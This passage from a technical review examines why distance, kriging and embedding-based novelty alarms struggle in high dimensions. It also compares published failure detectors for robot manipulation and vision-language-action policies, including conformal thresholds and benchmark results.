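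One correction is to increase the length scale in proportion to √d, as typical distances do. *Scalable Derivative Gaussian Processes via Exact Gradient Reduction* (2026) uses a similar rule, setting the length scale from the median distance between training inputs so that the correlation at that distance stays fixed. With ℓ = 0.5√d, the typical correlation is exp(−1/3), or 0.72, in any number of dimensions.

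But now the kriging variance hardly depends on the input. In many dimensions, all the distances are close to typical, so every training point has a correlation of about ρ = 0.72 with the new input and with every other training point. The kriging weights are then all equal, and the variance as a share of the sill is

1 − nρ² / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The kriging variance at a new input is 0.49 with one training point, 0.31 with ten and 0.29 with a hundred. It levels off at 1 − ρ, or 0.28, where ρ is the correlation between the field's values at any two inputs. The training points give information about the part of the field that all inputs share, which makes up 72% of its variance, and almost none about the rest.

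The plateau at 0.28 holds only while there are far fewer training points than dimensions. *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Doumont, Fan and colleagues, 2025) expands the squared-exponential kernel on a sphere into a constant, a linear part, a quadratic part and so on. This expansion approximately applies here because random points in a high-dimensional cube are all about equally far from its centre. The constant accounts for 72% of the variance, the linear part for 24%, the quadratic part for 4% and the rest for less than 1%. Once there are many more training points than dimensions, kriging learns the linear part too, and the variance falls to about 0.045. Learning the quadratic part in d dimensions takes many more than d²/2 points.

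An engineer with 50 independent demonstrations and 512 independent features would see a score of roughly 0.28 for nearly every typical input, and one with several thousand demonstrations would see about 0.05. The lower score is less reassuring than it looks because it largely reflects the assumption that the right action is almost a linear function of the features.

The new table is again hard to detect. With 100 inputs and few demonstrations, a table height of 1.5 raises the variance from 0.28 to 0.31, while the variance for ordinary inputs fluctuates by about 0.02 either way. A change that affects many inputs at once is much easier to detect. If all 100 inputs shifted by half their training range, the variance would rise to about 0.74. This kind of kriging alarm might therefore detect a lighting change across the whole image but miss a small obstacle in front of the mug.

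If the engineer knows that table height matters, they can give it its own, shorter length scale. With a length scale of 0.5 for table height and 5 for the other 99 inputs, the variance at the new table would usually be close to its maximum. This works for an input with a known meaning, which the numbers in an embedding rarely have.

### Why the data cannot settle the length scale

Ideally, the demonstrations would show whether the short or the long length scale is right. In low dimensions, the variogram can show this because the data include pairs of points at many different separations. In high dimensions, most of those separations are missing. *A Fixed-Radius Distance-Band Benchmark for Dimensionality-Reduction Fidelity* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which almost every pair of points is at a similar middle-to-far distance and very few are close.

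Among fifty random points in a 100-dimensional unit cube, nearly all pairs are between 3.3 and 4.9 apart. The variogram has no values at shorter distances, where it would show the nugget and the first part of the rise. If it is flat from 3.3 to 4.9, the range might be 3 or 0.3, or the whole variogram might be nugget. More data help little, because even among 10,000 random points, which form 50 million pairs, the closest pair is about 2.7 apart. Robot data contain closer pairs, but most are consecutive images from one demonstration, which make the variogram start too low.

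Fitting the length scale by maximum likelihood instead of from a variogram has a different problem. The software starts from a guess and follows the gradient, the direction in which the probability of the observed values rises. If the guess is so short that all correlations are practically zero, lengthening it slightly barely changes them, so the gradient vanishes.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Standard Gaussian Process Can Be Excellent for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, calculated that with random inputs and a starting length scale of 0.5, any given pair of points' contribution to the gradient is at least 99% likely to fall below rounding error in 205 or more dimensions. Like Liao and colleagues, they leave the factor of 2 out of the kernel, so their 0.5 corresponds to 0.35 in the usual formula. For the rougher Matérn 5/2 kernel, whose correlations fall more slowly at large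 distances, the threshold is 1,040 dimensions.

In another experiment, Gaussian processes were trained on 500 points from two test functions, with length scales starting at 0.5. With the squared-exponential kernel, they learned both functions well in 50 and 100 dimensions. At 200 dimensions, the length scales barely moved from 0.5, and the mean squared error rose from below 0.2 to about 1. The Matérn kernel began to fail at 400 dimensions.

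Adding a prior, which specifies in advance which length scales are plausible, gets the search for them moving but may also determine the result. Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi (2025), in *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, generated data in 50 dimensions with a true length scale of 1 and fitted them using a common prior that peaks at 1/3. Even with 1,000 observations, the estimates stayed at the prior's peak. A kriging alarm built on that fit would have greatly exaggerated the uncertainty, and the software's output might not have shown any problem. A simple check is to repeat the fit with different starting values and priors. If the estimates change with them, the data aren't determining the length scales.

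Fitting a separate length scale for each input is harder still. *Isotropic Gaussian Processes Improve Vanilla Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions* (Tang, Muthyala and Paulson, 2026) shows that the data constrain these length scales only through the weighted distances between pairs of training points. Ten points have 45 pairs, so with more than 45 inputs, some change to the length scales always leaves the fit exactly the same but can alter the prediction and variance at a new point. The simplest case is an input that never varies, such as table height when every demonstration uses the same table.

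With more pairs than inputs, the fit is no longer guaranteed to fail in this way, but it may still be poor because the data may constrain some length scales only weakly. Tang and colleagues tested a model with one shared length scale on data whose true length scales differed between inputs. Although the shared model was wrong by design, it gave held-out values a higher probability than the flexible model did at every dimension and sample size they reported. A shared length scale is therefore probably the safer starting point for an alarm, with exceptions for inputs that an engineer knows to be important.

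### Lessons from optimisation, and their limits

Much of this evidence comes from Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding the best settings of a system when each test takes a lot of time or money. The method fits a Gaussian process to the results so far and uses its predictions and variance to choose the next trial. Researchers long believed it stopped working with more than about 20 settings to tune.

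Work since 2024 has overturned that belief. Hvarfner and colleagues changed little more than the prior on the length scales, so that it favoured longer ones in proportion to √d. This ordinary method beat specialised ones on most of five practical problems with 124 to 6,392 settings. Xu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on 11 problems with up to 388 settings, using either Matérn kernels or a better starting length scale. Papenmeier and colleagues matched the best methods without a prior on the length scales, by starting the length-scale search at √d/10 and adding trials close to the best settings found so far.

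The later papers suggest that growing length scales do not give trustworthy variances in high dimensions. Papenmeier and colleagues present evidence that success with around 1,000 settings comes from searching near good solutions rather than from a model that fits well. They add that two popular test problems have a simple structure that favours long length scales. If a function varies quickly, a Gaussian process needs a short length scale and cannot model the function everywhere.

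Doumont and colleagues mapped the inputs onto a sphere and replaced the usual kernel with a linear one. Their method matched the best optimisers on problems with 60 to more than 6,000 input dimensions. They also trained the models on 400 evenly spread points and tested them on 100 others. The linear models generally predicted worse than the squared-exponential model. On points that an optimiser had chosen, the models were about equally accurate, possibly because optimisers tend to pick points close together, where a linear function is a good approximation.

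Unlike an optimiser, which chooses its own inputs and only needs to find a better setting from time to time, an extrapolation alarm has to work for whatever input arrives, and a single missed warning can matter. The linear model also shows how different the two tasks can be. Doumont and colleagues used 20,000 trials with 256 inputs in their molecule-design tests, so they had far more data than coefficients. With that much data, a linear model's variance can be tiny even in a wide gap between clusters of data. None of these optimisation studies tested whether the variance detects unfamiliar inputs.

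Tang and colleagues found that one shared length scale gave better optimisation results than separate ones in most of their tests, but separate ones did better when the true length scales varied most and could differ by up to a factor of 199. A robot's inputs could well be that uneven, since moving a mug a few centimetres can matter more than any change in the colour of the wall.

### Measuring distance in a learned embedding

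The usual way out is to stop measuring distance between raw inputs. Deep kernel learning puts a neural network φ in front of an ordinary kernel C:

k(x, x′) = C(φ(x), φ(x′))

Training adjusts the network and the kernel's parameters together, so that inputs that need similar outputs end up close to each other. For a grasping policy, the network could learn to map each image to a few numbers that describe the mug and don't depend on the wall or the tablecloth. The kriging formula then works in a space with few effective dimensions, where a length scale is easier to estimate.

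van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, studied why the method nonetheless gives unreliable uncertainty estimates in practice. They found that without constraints, training pushes inputs that are far from the training data onto the same features as training inputs. This is feature collapse. If a kettle's features lie a tenth of a length scale from those of a demonstrated mug, the squared-exponential correlation is 0.995 and the kriging variance is 1% of the sill. The kriging calculation is correct, but the information that the object is a kettle disappeared before it began.

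Part of the cause lies in the quantity that training maximises. Papenmeier and colleagues describe it as combining a measure of fit with a complexity penalty of ½ log |K|, where |K| is the determinant of the covariance matrix. For two noiseless training points with variance 1 and correlation ρ, the penalty is ½ log(1 − ρ²). Raising the correlation from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the penalty from −0.83 to −1.96. A network can therefore improve its score by moving inputs closer together, as long as the fit does not suffer. If the training data contain no kettles, moving kettles close to mugs does not worsen the fit.

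An ordinary policy's embedding can collapse too, even though its training doesn't involve a kernel. Training a network to reproduce actions doesn't require it to preserve differences between inputs that never affected the action. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) suggests that feature collapse may be why earlier methods based on distance or density in feature space did not match deep ensembles.

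### Networks that preserve distance

Van Amersfoort and colleagues' remedy is to make the network approximately preserve distances. The condition, called a bi-Lipschitz constraint, is

a ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ b ‖x − x′‖

for some positive numbers a and b. The lower limit prevents collapse, because different inputs must have different features. The upper limit keeps the features from changing wildly after a small change in the input.

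A common way to roughly preserve distances between inputs is to use residual layers, which add a correction g(x) to their input instead of replacing it. Spectral normalisation keeps the correction from stretching distances by more than a factor c, which is set below 1. Two inputs at distance D then have corrections that differ by at most cD, so after one layer the inputs are between (1 − c)D and (1 + c)D apart. Ten layers with c = 0.1 keep every distance between 0.35 and 2.6 times its original value. With c = 0.5, the limits are 0.001 and 58, so the guarantee still holds but distinct inputs can end up almost indistinguishable.

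The resulting model, DUE, was as fast and accurate as a standard network and gave better uncertainty estimates than earlier deep kernels and other methods that need only one run of the network. *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) uses the same kind of constraint in a model with many outputs.

The constraint improves uncertainty estimates, but it is less clear why. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) points out that the proof does not cover the image networks that researchers actually use. These networks contain layers that shrink the image, which is equivalent to preserving distance and then discarding values. If a layer keeps every second pixel in each direction, it discards three quarters of them, and two images that differ only in the discarded pixels become identical. Most studies also get better results with c above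 1, where the lower limit no longer applies, so the constraint does not guarantee against collapse in either case.

Even a perfect guarantee that the network preserves pixel distances would have a drawback for robots, because the network would also preserve the large but harmless differences that a small camera movement causes. If it preserves everything, the embedding has the same concentration of distances that it was meant to avoid, but if it discards too much, the alarm misses the kettle. As with the angle of the mug's handle, the right amount to discard cannot be determined from demonstrations alone.

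An engineer can at least test for both faults by making harmless changes to the scene, such as moving the camera slightly or changing the tablecloth, and important ones, such as turning the mug's handle or replacing the mug with a kettle. If the important changes move the embedding no more than the harmless ones do, an alarm based on embedding distance cannot distinguish them.

Another approach leaves the network unchanged but measures distance between its features differently. *Combining Statistical Depth and Fermat Distance for Uncertainty Quantification* (Nguyen, Gamboa and colleagues, 2024) uses the Fermat distance, which finds the path through the training points with the smallest total, where each hop adds its length raised to a power such as 3. With a power of 3, two hops of length 1 add 2 to the total, but a single hop of length 2 adds 8, so the path with the smallest total follows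 the data and avoids gaps.

Nguyen and colleagues then score each input by its depth, which is the share of training-point pairs in which the two points are at least as far from each other as each is from the input. On two crescent-shaped clusters, this score followed the curves, but a Gaussian fit, as in a Mahalanobis alarm, did not. The original path calculation started at the training point nearest the input and ignored the distance between them, so a remote input scored the same as an ordinary one. They fixed this by including that distance in the calculation.

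This could suit robot data, since images from a moving arm trace curves through the embedding. However, the tests involved classification, with a separate depth for each class, and demonstrations have no obvious classes. The method also assumes that dissimilar inputs have distant features. If the embedding maps a kettle and a mug to the same point, the distance between them is zero however it is measured.

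### Failures, symptoms and remedies

| Method | What goes wrong | Symptom | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | Nearly every new input lies outside it | Alarms on almost all held-out inputs | Measure distance to the training data in fewer dimensions |
| Nearest-neighbour distances and counts | Near and far examples are almost equally distant | A slightly larger radius multiplies the count, and a large change in one input goes unnoticed | Use an embedding with few effective dimensions, and also check known variables separately |
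| Environmental similarity | Ordinary inputs are extreme on at least one variable | Negative scores for most held-out inputs | Use fewer variables or more independent demonstrations |
| Kriging with a short, fixed length scale | Correlations fall to practically zero | A score of 1 everywhere, even near demonstrations | Let the length scale grow with √d |
| Kriging with a length scale proportional to √d | All typical inputs are about equally correlated with the data | Nearly the same variance for familiar inputs and for those with one large change | Shorten the length scale for inputs known to matter |
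| Fitted length scales | There are few close pairs, and gradients vanish | The estimate follows the starting value or the prior | Try several starting values and priors, a Matérn kernel, or one shared length scale |
| Deep kernels and policy embeddings | Different inputs have nearly the same features | Low variance for a visibly unfamiliar object | Constrain the network to preserve distances |
| Distance-preserving networks | Irrelevant differences remain, and shrinking layers break the guarantee | Alarms after harmless camera movements, or missed fine detail | Test the embedding with controlled changes |

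## Do these signals predict the failures of real policies?

The closest test of kriging variance on a policy's demonstrations, from 2021, used the equivalent variance of a Gaussian process. Later, larger robot experiments tested distances between embeddings, which are closely related to kriging variance but not identical to it.

### A Gaussian process fitted to demonstrations

*On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2021) studies simulated robots that learn by trial and error with help from an expert's demonstrations. A reference policy fitted to the demonstrations gives an average action and a variance for every state, and training penalises the learner for departing from this policy. The main part of the penalty is the squared difference between the two policies' average actions, divided by twice the reference policy's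 variance. If the average actions differ by 0.1, this term is 0.005 with a variance of 1 and 0.5 with a variance of 0.01. The variance should therefore be small near the demonstrations, where copying the expert makes sense, and large elsewhere, where the reference policy is extrapolating.

In a task where a five-fingered hand opens a door, the Gaussian process's variance was small near the 25 demonstrations and large elsewhere. A neural network trained to output its own variance also had small variance along the demonstrations, but its variance fell almost to zero away from them.

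To test how much this mattered, Rudner and colleagues gave several reference policies the same average action and changed only the variance. The average action alone opened the door in about 80% of attempts. With the Gaussian process's variance, the learner eventually succeeded nearly every time. With variances from neural networks, including deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, its success rate never exceeded 20% and eventually fell. Keeping the neural network variances above a minimum of about 0.01 did not help.

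This is good evidence that the variance was high in the right places, but it doesn't test whether high variance predicts failure. The variance was used to guide training, and nobody checked whether it was higher in the attempts that failed. The input was also a list of 39 numbers describing the state, not a camera image. The states in a demonstration follow a path, so their effective dimension was probably much lower than 39. If they had filled the whole space, it would have had too many dimensions for kriging.

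### From a score to an alarm

To turn a variance or a distance into an alarm, an engineer has to choose a threshold. Robot researchers usually set it from held-out data using conformal prediction, which doesn't require the scores to follow a particular distribution.

Suppose an engineer has 50 successful rollouts not used to fit the detector and wants false alarms in at most 5% of successful rollouts. The engineer records the highest score in each rollout and sorts the 50 values from lowest to highest. The threshold is the value at position 0.95 × 51, rounded up to 49, which is the second highest. If a new successful rollout comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to have any of the 51 ranks among the combined scores. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top two, which has a probability of 2/51, or 3.9%. Agia proves a similar bound on the probability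 that a successful rollout triggers a false alarm at any point.

The calculation has to use the highest score in each rollout. A threshold that only 5% of individual images exceed could still set off an alarm in most rollouts, because each rollout contains hundreds of images.

The 3.9% is an average over the sets of 50 rollouts that the engineer might have collected. Any one set has about a 3% chance of giving a false alarm rate above 10%. With ten rollouts, the number Agia had for a test on a real robot, even a threshold at the highest score allows false alarms in 1 of 11 successful rollouts, or 9%.

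The guarantee doesn't cover failures. A detector that outputs random numbers would satisfy it but catch only about 4% of failed rollouts. Agia points out that guaranteeing that a detector catches failures would require data from failed rollouts too.

The guarantee also lapses when conditions change, because the new rollout is no longer interchangeable with the other 50. If the robot moves to a kitchen with different lighting, every successful rollout there might score higher than all 50 from the old kitchen, and the false alarm rate could reach 100%. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with clutter, new objects and reworded instructions. An extrapolation alarm is most useful in new conditions, which the guarantee mostly doesn't cover.

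### Predicting which conditions cause failures

*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether distances between embeddings can predict how well a policy will do in a new setting before the robot is run there. The robot arm grasps objects on a table. A motion planner supplied more than 3,000 demonstrations, all with the same lighting and pink background.

The two policies trained on this data were a hybrid, which chooses between planning a path to a target point and predicting detailed actions, and an ordinary Diffusion Policy. Each succeeded in about 65% of 30 trials under training conditions.

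For each new condition, Majumdar and colleagues created 100 images by using an image-editing model to change images from the start of held-out demonstrations, for example by adding a person beside the table. They calculated the average distance from each edited image's embedding to the five or ten nearest training embeddings. This score resembles the dissimilarity index but has no importance weights.

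The threshold again came from conformal prediction, but it was set so that about 35% of unedited held-out images exceeded it, to match the policy's failure rate rather than to keep false alarms rare. The predicted success rate in a new condition is the share of edited images below the threshold. If 90% of the images edited to show a changed table exceed it, the predicted success rate is 10%.

More than 500 trials on the real robot tested the predictions, with at least 20 trials for each policy in each of twelve conditions. The conditions were three colours of light, three colours of table background, four added objects, a person close to the table, and a different table height. The predictions were also repeated with real images from the start of these trials.

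| Policy | Images | Rank correlation between predicted and actual success | Average error in predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | Edited | 0.8 | 0.10 |
| Diffusion Policy | Edited | 0.7 | 0.19 |
| Hybrid | Real | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| Diffusion Policy | Real | 0.8 | 0.21 |

Majumdar and colleagues consider an error of 0.19 to be roughly within the noise of 20 trials. That seems generous, because chance alone makes a success rate measured in 20 trials differ from the true rate by at most about 0.09 on average. The hybrid policy's error of 0.10 is therefore about as low as this experiment could measure, but the Diffusion Policy's error is about twice as large.

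The table height is the most impressive case. Changing it by a few centimetres cut the hybrid policy's success rate from about 65% to 10%, while a person standing nearby made little difference. The embedding distances correctly predicted that the height would do much more damage, which is surprising because the demonstrations included objects all over the table. In the earlier example with 100 independent inputs, a new table height barely changed the distance to the training data. Here, it moves every object relative to the overhead camera, so it probably changes many of the embedding's numbers at once.

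The predictions for the hybrid policy were clearly worse with real images than with edited ones. Majumdar and colleagues note that they had only about 20 real images per condition, which makes the predictions noisier. This is plausible, but real images also avoid editing flaws, such as shadows that don't change with the light, so the low prediction error with edited images may be partly luck.

The Diffusion Policy's embedding has 264,195 dimensions, compared with 512 for the hybrid policy's. Predictions using this larger embedding improved with more neighbours or fewer reference images, which fits the earlier point that a single nearest neighbour becomes unreliable in many dimensions.

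The predictions were also useful for deciding what to demonstrate next. Majumdar and colleagues collected about 100 demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst predictions for the hybrid policy: blue light, the new table height and a blue background. After further training, success rose by a factor of two to seven in those conditions and by a factor of two to five under the other lights and backgrounds. This suggests that the distances reflected a shortage of data and not just noisy demonstrations, although any extra data might have produced part of the gain.

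All these results concern average success in a condition, but a deployed robot needs a detector that identifies which rollouts are about to fail.

### Mahalanobis distance during a rollout

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, June 2026) tested such a detector on two vision-language-action models, X-VLA (0.9 billion parameters) and π0.5 (3.6 billion). Models of this kind are policies that start from a network pretrained on images and text, and turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. The researchers fine-tuned both models on demonstrations of six real tasks, then recorded about 80 rollouts for each policy.

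The novelty score is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the features in the policy's last layer to those of the fine-tuning data, which ranks inputs almost exactly as kriging with a linear kernel does. Both models generate actions from random noise, which also affects the features, so the detector always uses the same noise. Each model plans a sequence of actions at once, so the detector calculates a distance for each position in the sequence and takes the largest.

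They combined this with a check that doesn't use the training data. The robot carries out only the first few actions of each plan before making a new one, so consecutive plans overlap in time. If these plans repeatedly put the hand in different places for the same moment, the policy is probably failing. The combined detector raises an alarm if either score crosses its threshold.

The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for each task. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of failures that the detector catches. A perfect detector scores 1, and a useless one scores about the policy's failure rate. Scores are therefore easier to compare within one policy and task than between tasks.

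| Task | X-VLA, Mahalanobis | X-VLA, consistency | X-VLA, both | π0.5, Mahalanobis | π0.5, consistency | π0.5, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Drawer | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Cups | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Kitchen | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Stack T | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
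| Mixer | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

Mahalanobis distance alone averages 0.91 for X-VLA and 0.72 for π0.5. Adding the consistency check raises these averages to 0.94 and 0.77. But the consistency check alone does about as well as the combination for X-VLA and better for π0.5, where it averages 0.83. On these tasks, disagreement between plans was usually a better sign of failure than novelty.

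Novelty also typically gave earlier warnings than the consistency check when the two were about equally accurate. It tended to do better when a policy kept repeating the same failed attempt or fell back on default movements, because consecutive plans agree in those cases.

Seligmann and colleagues also tried two other novelty scores on the same features: random network distillation and a score from FAIL-Detect, a 2025 detector that trains a separate network to estimate how typical an embedding is.

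| Novelty score | Average for X-VLA | Average for π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Random network distillation | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| FAIL-Detect's score | 0.90 | 0.76 |

The choice of features affected the scores much more than the choice of formula. When Seligmann and colleagues used features with varying noise, from every step of the action-generating process, random network distillation's score on π0.5 fell from 0.73 to 0.49. A kriging variance calculated from the same features might therefore perform much like these three, though the researchers did not test one.

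### Detectors that learn from failures

Novelty detectors can work without examples of failure. SAFE, another detector from 2025, instead trains a small network on the policy's internal features from both successful and failed rollouts. FIPER, also from 2025, needs no examples of failure. It combines random network distillation with the entropy of many sampled actions, which measures how much the samples differ. This entropy is somewhat like the spread of an ensemble's predictions, except that all the samples come from one policy.

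*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches on LIBERO-10, a simulated set of household tasks. It also introduced a detector, Hide-and-Seek, which learns from failed rollouts without anyone marking the moment of failure. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful rollouts without an alarm. Guessing scores 50%. "New" tasks are ones left out of the detector's own data.

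| Detector | OpenVLA, known tasks | OpenVLA, new tasks | π0, known tasks | π0, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 67% | 51% | 79% | 63% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 76% | 64% | 58% | 62% |
| Random network distillation | 53% | 51% | 71% | 52% |
| FAIL-Detect's score | 66% | 55% | 79% | 68% |
| FIPER's action entropy | 61% | 60% | 67% | 61% |
| SAFE (the better of two versions) | 82% | 78% | 87% | 80% |
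| Hide-and-Seek | 85% | 83% | 89% | 89% |

The detectors that learn to classify failures did best throughout. Park and colleagues also gave the distance-based methods embeddings from failed rollouts, so access to failures doesn't explain the difference. Mahalanobis distance lost about 15 points on new tasks with both policies, and SAFE lost 5 to 7. The policy may have trained on tasks that are new to the detector, so a large distance on those tasks may reflect a gap in the detector's data rather than the policy's.

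The detectors' ranking was less consistent on a real robot running π0.5. In kitchen tasks the detectors had been trained on, FAIL-Detect scored 90% and SAFE scored 85%. In tasks with cubes, SAFE scored 99% on tasks seen in training and 80% on new ones, while Mahalanobis distance scored 68% on both.

Results also vary between research teams. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) tested several of the same detectors on LIBERO-10. With π0, random network distillation and SAFE both scored 87%. With OpenVLA, the complete FIPER detector scored 81% and SAFE 69%. The two studies used different false alarm settings and may have differed in other details. A ten-point lead in one study is therefore weak evidence that a method will be better on another robot.

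A detector can also score well on accuracy but warn late. On average, FIPER's alarms in the OpenVLA test came 81% of the way through a failed rollout (counting missed failures as 100%), when the robot may already have dropped the mug.

None of these comparisons includes an ensemble of separately trained policies, presumably because training several models with billions of parameters is expensive.

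SAFECAST tries to make SAFE more reliable in new conditions. Rajaprakash and colleagues ran the policy again with deliberate changes, such as distracting objects and paraphrased instructions, and added these rollouts to the data used to train the detector and set its threshold. They report F1, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1, averaged over nine threshold settings.

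| Policy and setting | Always raising an alarm | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real robot | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE in all four settings. But for π0 on the real robot, an alarm that always went off would have scored higher than either method. That alarm's F1 score of 0.73 implies that about 58% of the rollouts failed, and a constant alarm gets a high F1 when failures are common. The two methods' scores are also averages that include very strict thresholds, so a single well-chosen threshold might do better.

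Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that the added rollouts do not restore the conformal guarantee. The rollouts help if the new conditions resemble the deliberate changes, but performance may still fall under other conditions.

### Novelty without failure

In one of Agia's simulated tasks, two mobile robots close a box. The policy succeeded in 91% of rollouts with boxes like those in training and 41% with boxes of other sizes and proportions. Three detectors measured how far each image's embedding was from the image embeddings in 50 successful rollouts. They raised no alarm in 95% to 98% of successful rollouts with familiar boxes, but all three raised an alarm in every rollout with the changed boxes, including the successful ones.

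The detectors correctly flagged the boxes as new every time, but this did not help predict which attempts would fail. Their alarms were correct 59% of the time only because 59% of the attempts failed. A detector that compared successive plans, similar to the consistency check in VLA-FAIL, caught 99% of the failures with changed boxes and raised no alarm in 93% of the successes. Embedding distance did much better in a different task, pushing an object into position, where unfamiliar states happened to coincide with failure.

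Novel inputs are especially likely to be harmless when the policy is pretrained. The detector in VLA-FAIL measures distance from the fine-tuning data, so it could flag a red mug that the policy may have learned to recognize in its earlier training. Kriging variance calculated from the fine-tuning data would have the same problem.

When failures are rare, false alarms can also outnumber correct ones. Suppose a detector catches 80% of failures and raises an alarm in 20% of successful rollouts, which gives a balanced accuracy of 80%. If 50 of 1,000 rollouts fail, the detector produces 40 correct alarms and 190 false ones. A robot that asked a person for help at every alarm would interrupt them 230 times to prevent at most 40 failures.

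*TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that an unfamiliar input can also appear too early, before a robot needs help, while inconsistent actions may appear only after it has made a mistake. The method therefore monitors the features that pass from the vision-language part of the model to the part that generates actions. It scores how much of a feature vector lies outside the main directions of variation in the demonstrations. This score could reveal novelty in directions that hardly vary during training, which ordinary distance tends to miss.

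They set the first threshold from the highest scores of successful rollouts, then adjust it each time an expert takes over. If the expert begins by reversing the robot's last movement, help came too late, so they lower the threshold. If the policy would have acted much as the expert did, help came too early, so they raise it. The adjusted threshold reflects when the robot needs help, not just when an input is unusual, but the original guarantee about false alarms no longer applies.

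### Failure without novelty

Suppose someone fills a familiar mug with sand. The camera image looks the same as in the demonstrations, so its embedding is the same and every score based on that embedding is low. The policy grips as usual and the mug slips. Majumdar and colleagues list changes that don't affect appearance, such as a different mass, among the failures their method cannot find.

Kriging cannot detect these failures either, because the mug's weight is not one of its coordinates. If the demonstrations had included mugs of many weights, the variation in the correct grip would have appeared in the variogram as part of the nugget. Once the arm starts to lift, its joint readings might reveal the extra load, but an alarm could use those readings only if the embedding includes them.

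A policy can also fail on an input it has enough information to handle. Seligmann and colleagues warn that their detector can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, since both the features and the plans may look normal. In Agia's tests, comparing successive plans had the same weakness, catching only 44% of failures in tasks where the policy mostly failed by behaving consistently but making no progress. Adding a vision-language model that judged progress from a video of the attempt raised this to 93%, but also raised the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points.

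Liu and colleagues address cases where a scene looks normal until the robot begins a bad action. Their detector, ReAP, learns from successful and failed rollouts to estimate risk from the current image. A second network predicts how the image's embedding will change if the robot carries out its planned actions, and the detector scores that prediction too. With OpenVLA, using both scores instead of only the current image's score moved the average alarm from 45% to 33% of the way through a failed rollout and raised balanced accuracy from 74% to 77%. This could help with a badly aimed grasp, but not with the mug full of sand, because neither the image nor the planned actions show how heavy the mug is.

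### Uncertainty methods from language models

OpenVLA outputs its actions as a sequence of tokens, like a language model, so Park and colleagues could also test uncertainty measures developed for language models. The simplest measures treat the model as uncertain when the probabilities it assigns to its tokens are low or evenly spread. Four measures of this kind had balanced accuracies between 49% and 53%, no better than guessing.

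Two other measures, developed to detect false statements by language models, compare several outputs sampled for the same input. One groups the outputs and measures how evenly they are spread among the groups. With OpenVLA, it scored 55% on known tasks and 57% on new ones. The other, EigenScore, scored 66% and 67%, better than Mahalanobis distance on new tasks but worse than SAFE on both kinds of task.

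These measures all describe the spread of the model's outputs rather than how far an input is from the training data, so none resembles kriging variance.

These robot studies do not test text-only models or software agents, so they leave open whether a kriging-like variance could predict errors in those systems. Testing this would also be difficult. Seligmann and colleagues point out that their detector needs a pass through the fine-tuning data, which may take a lot of compute, and the data may be unavailable. For a large language model, the relevant data would include its pretraining text, which few people outside the developer can use.
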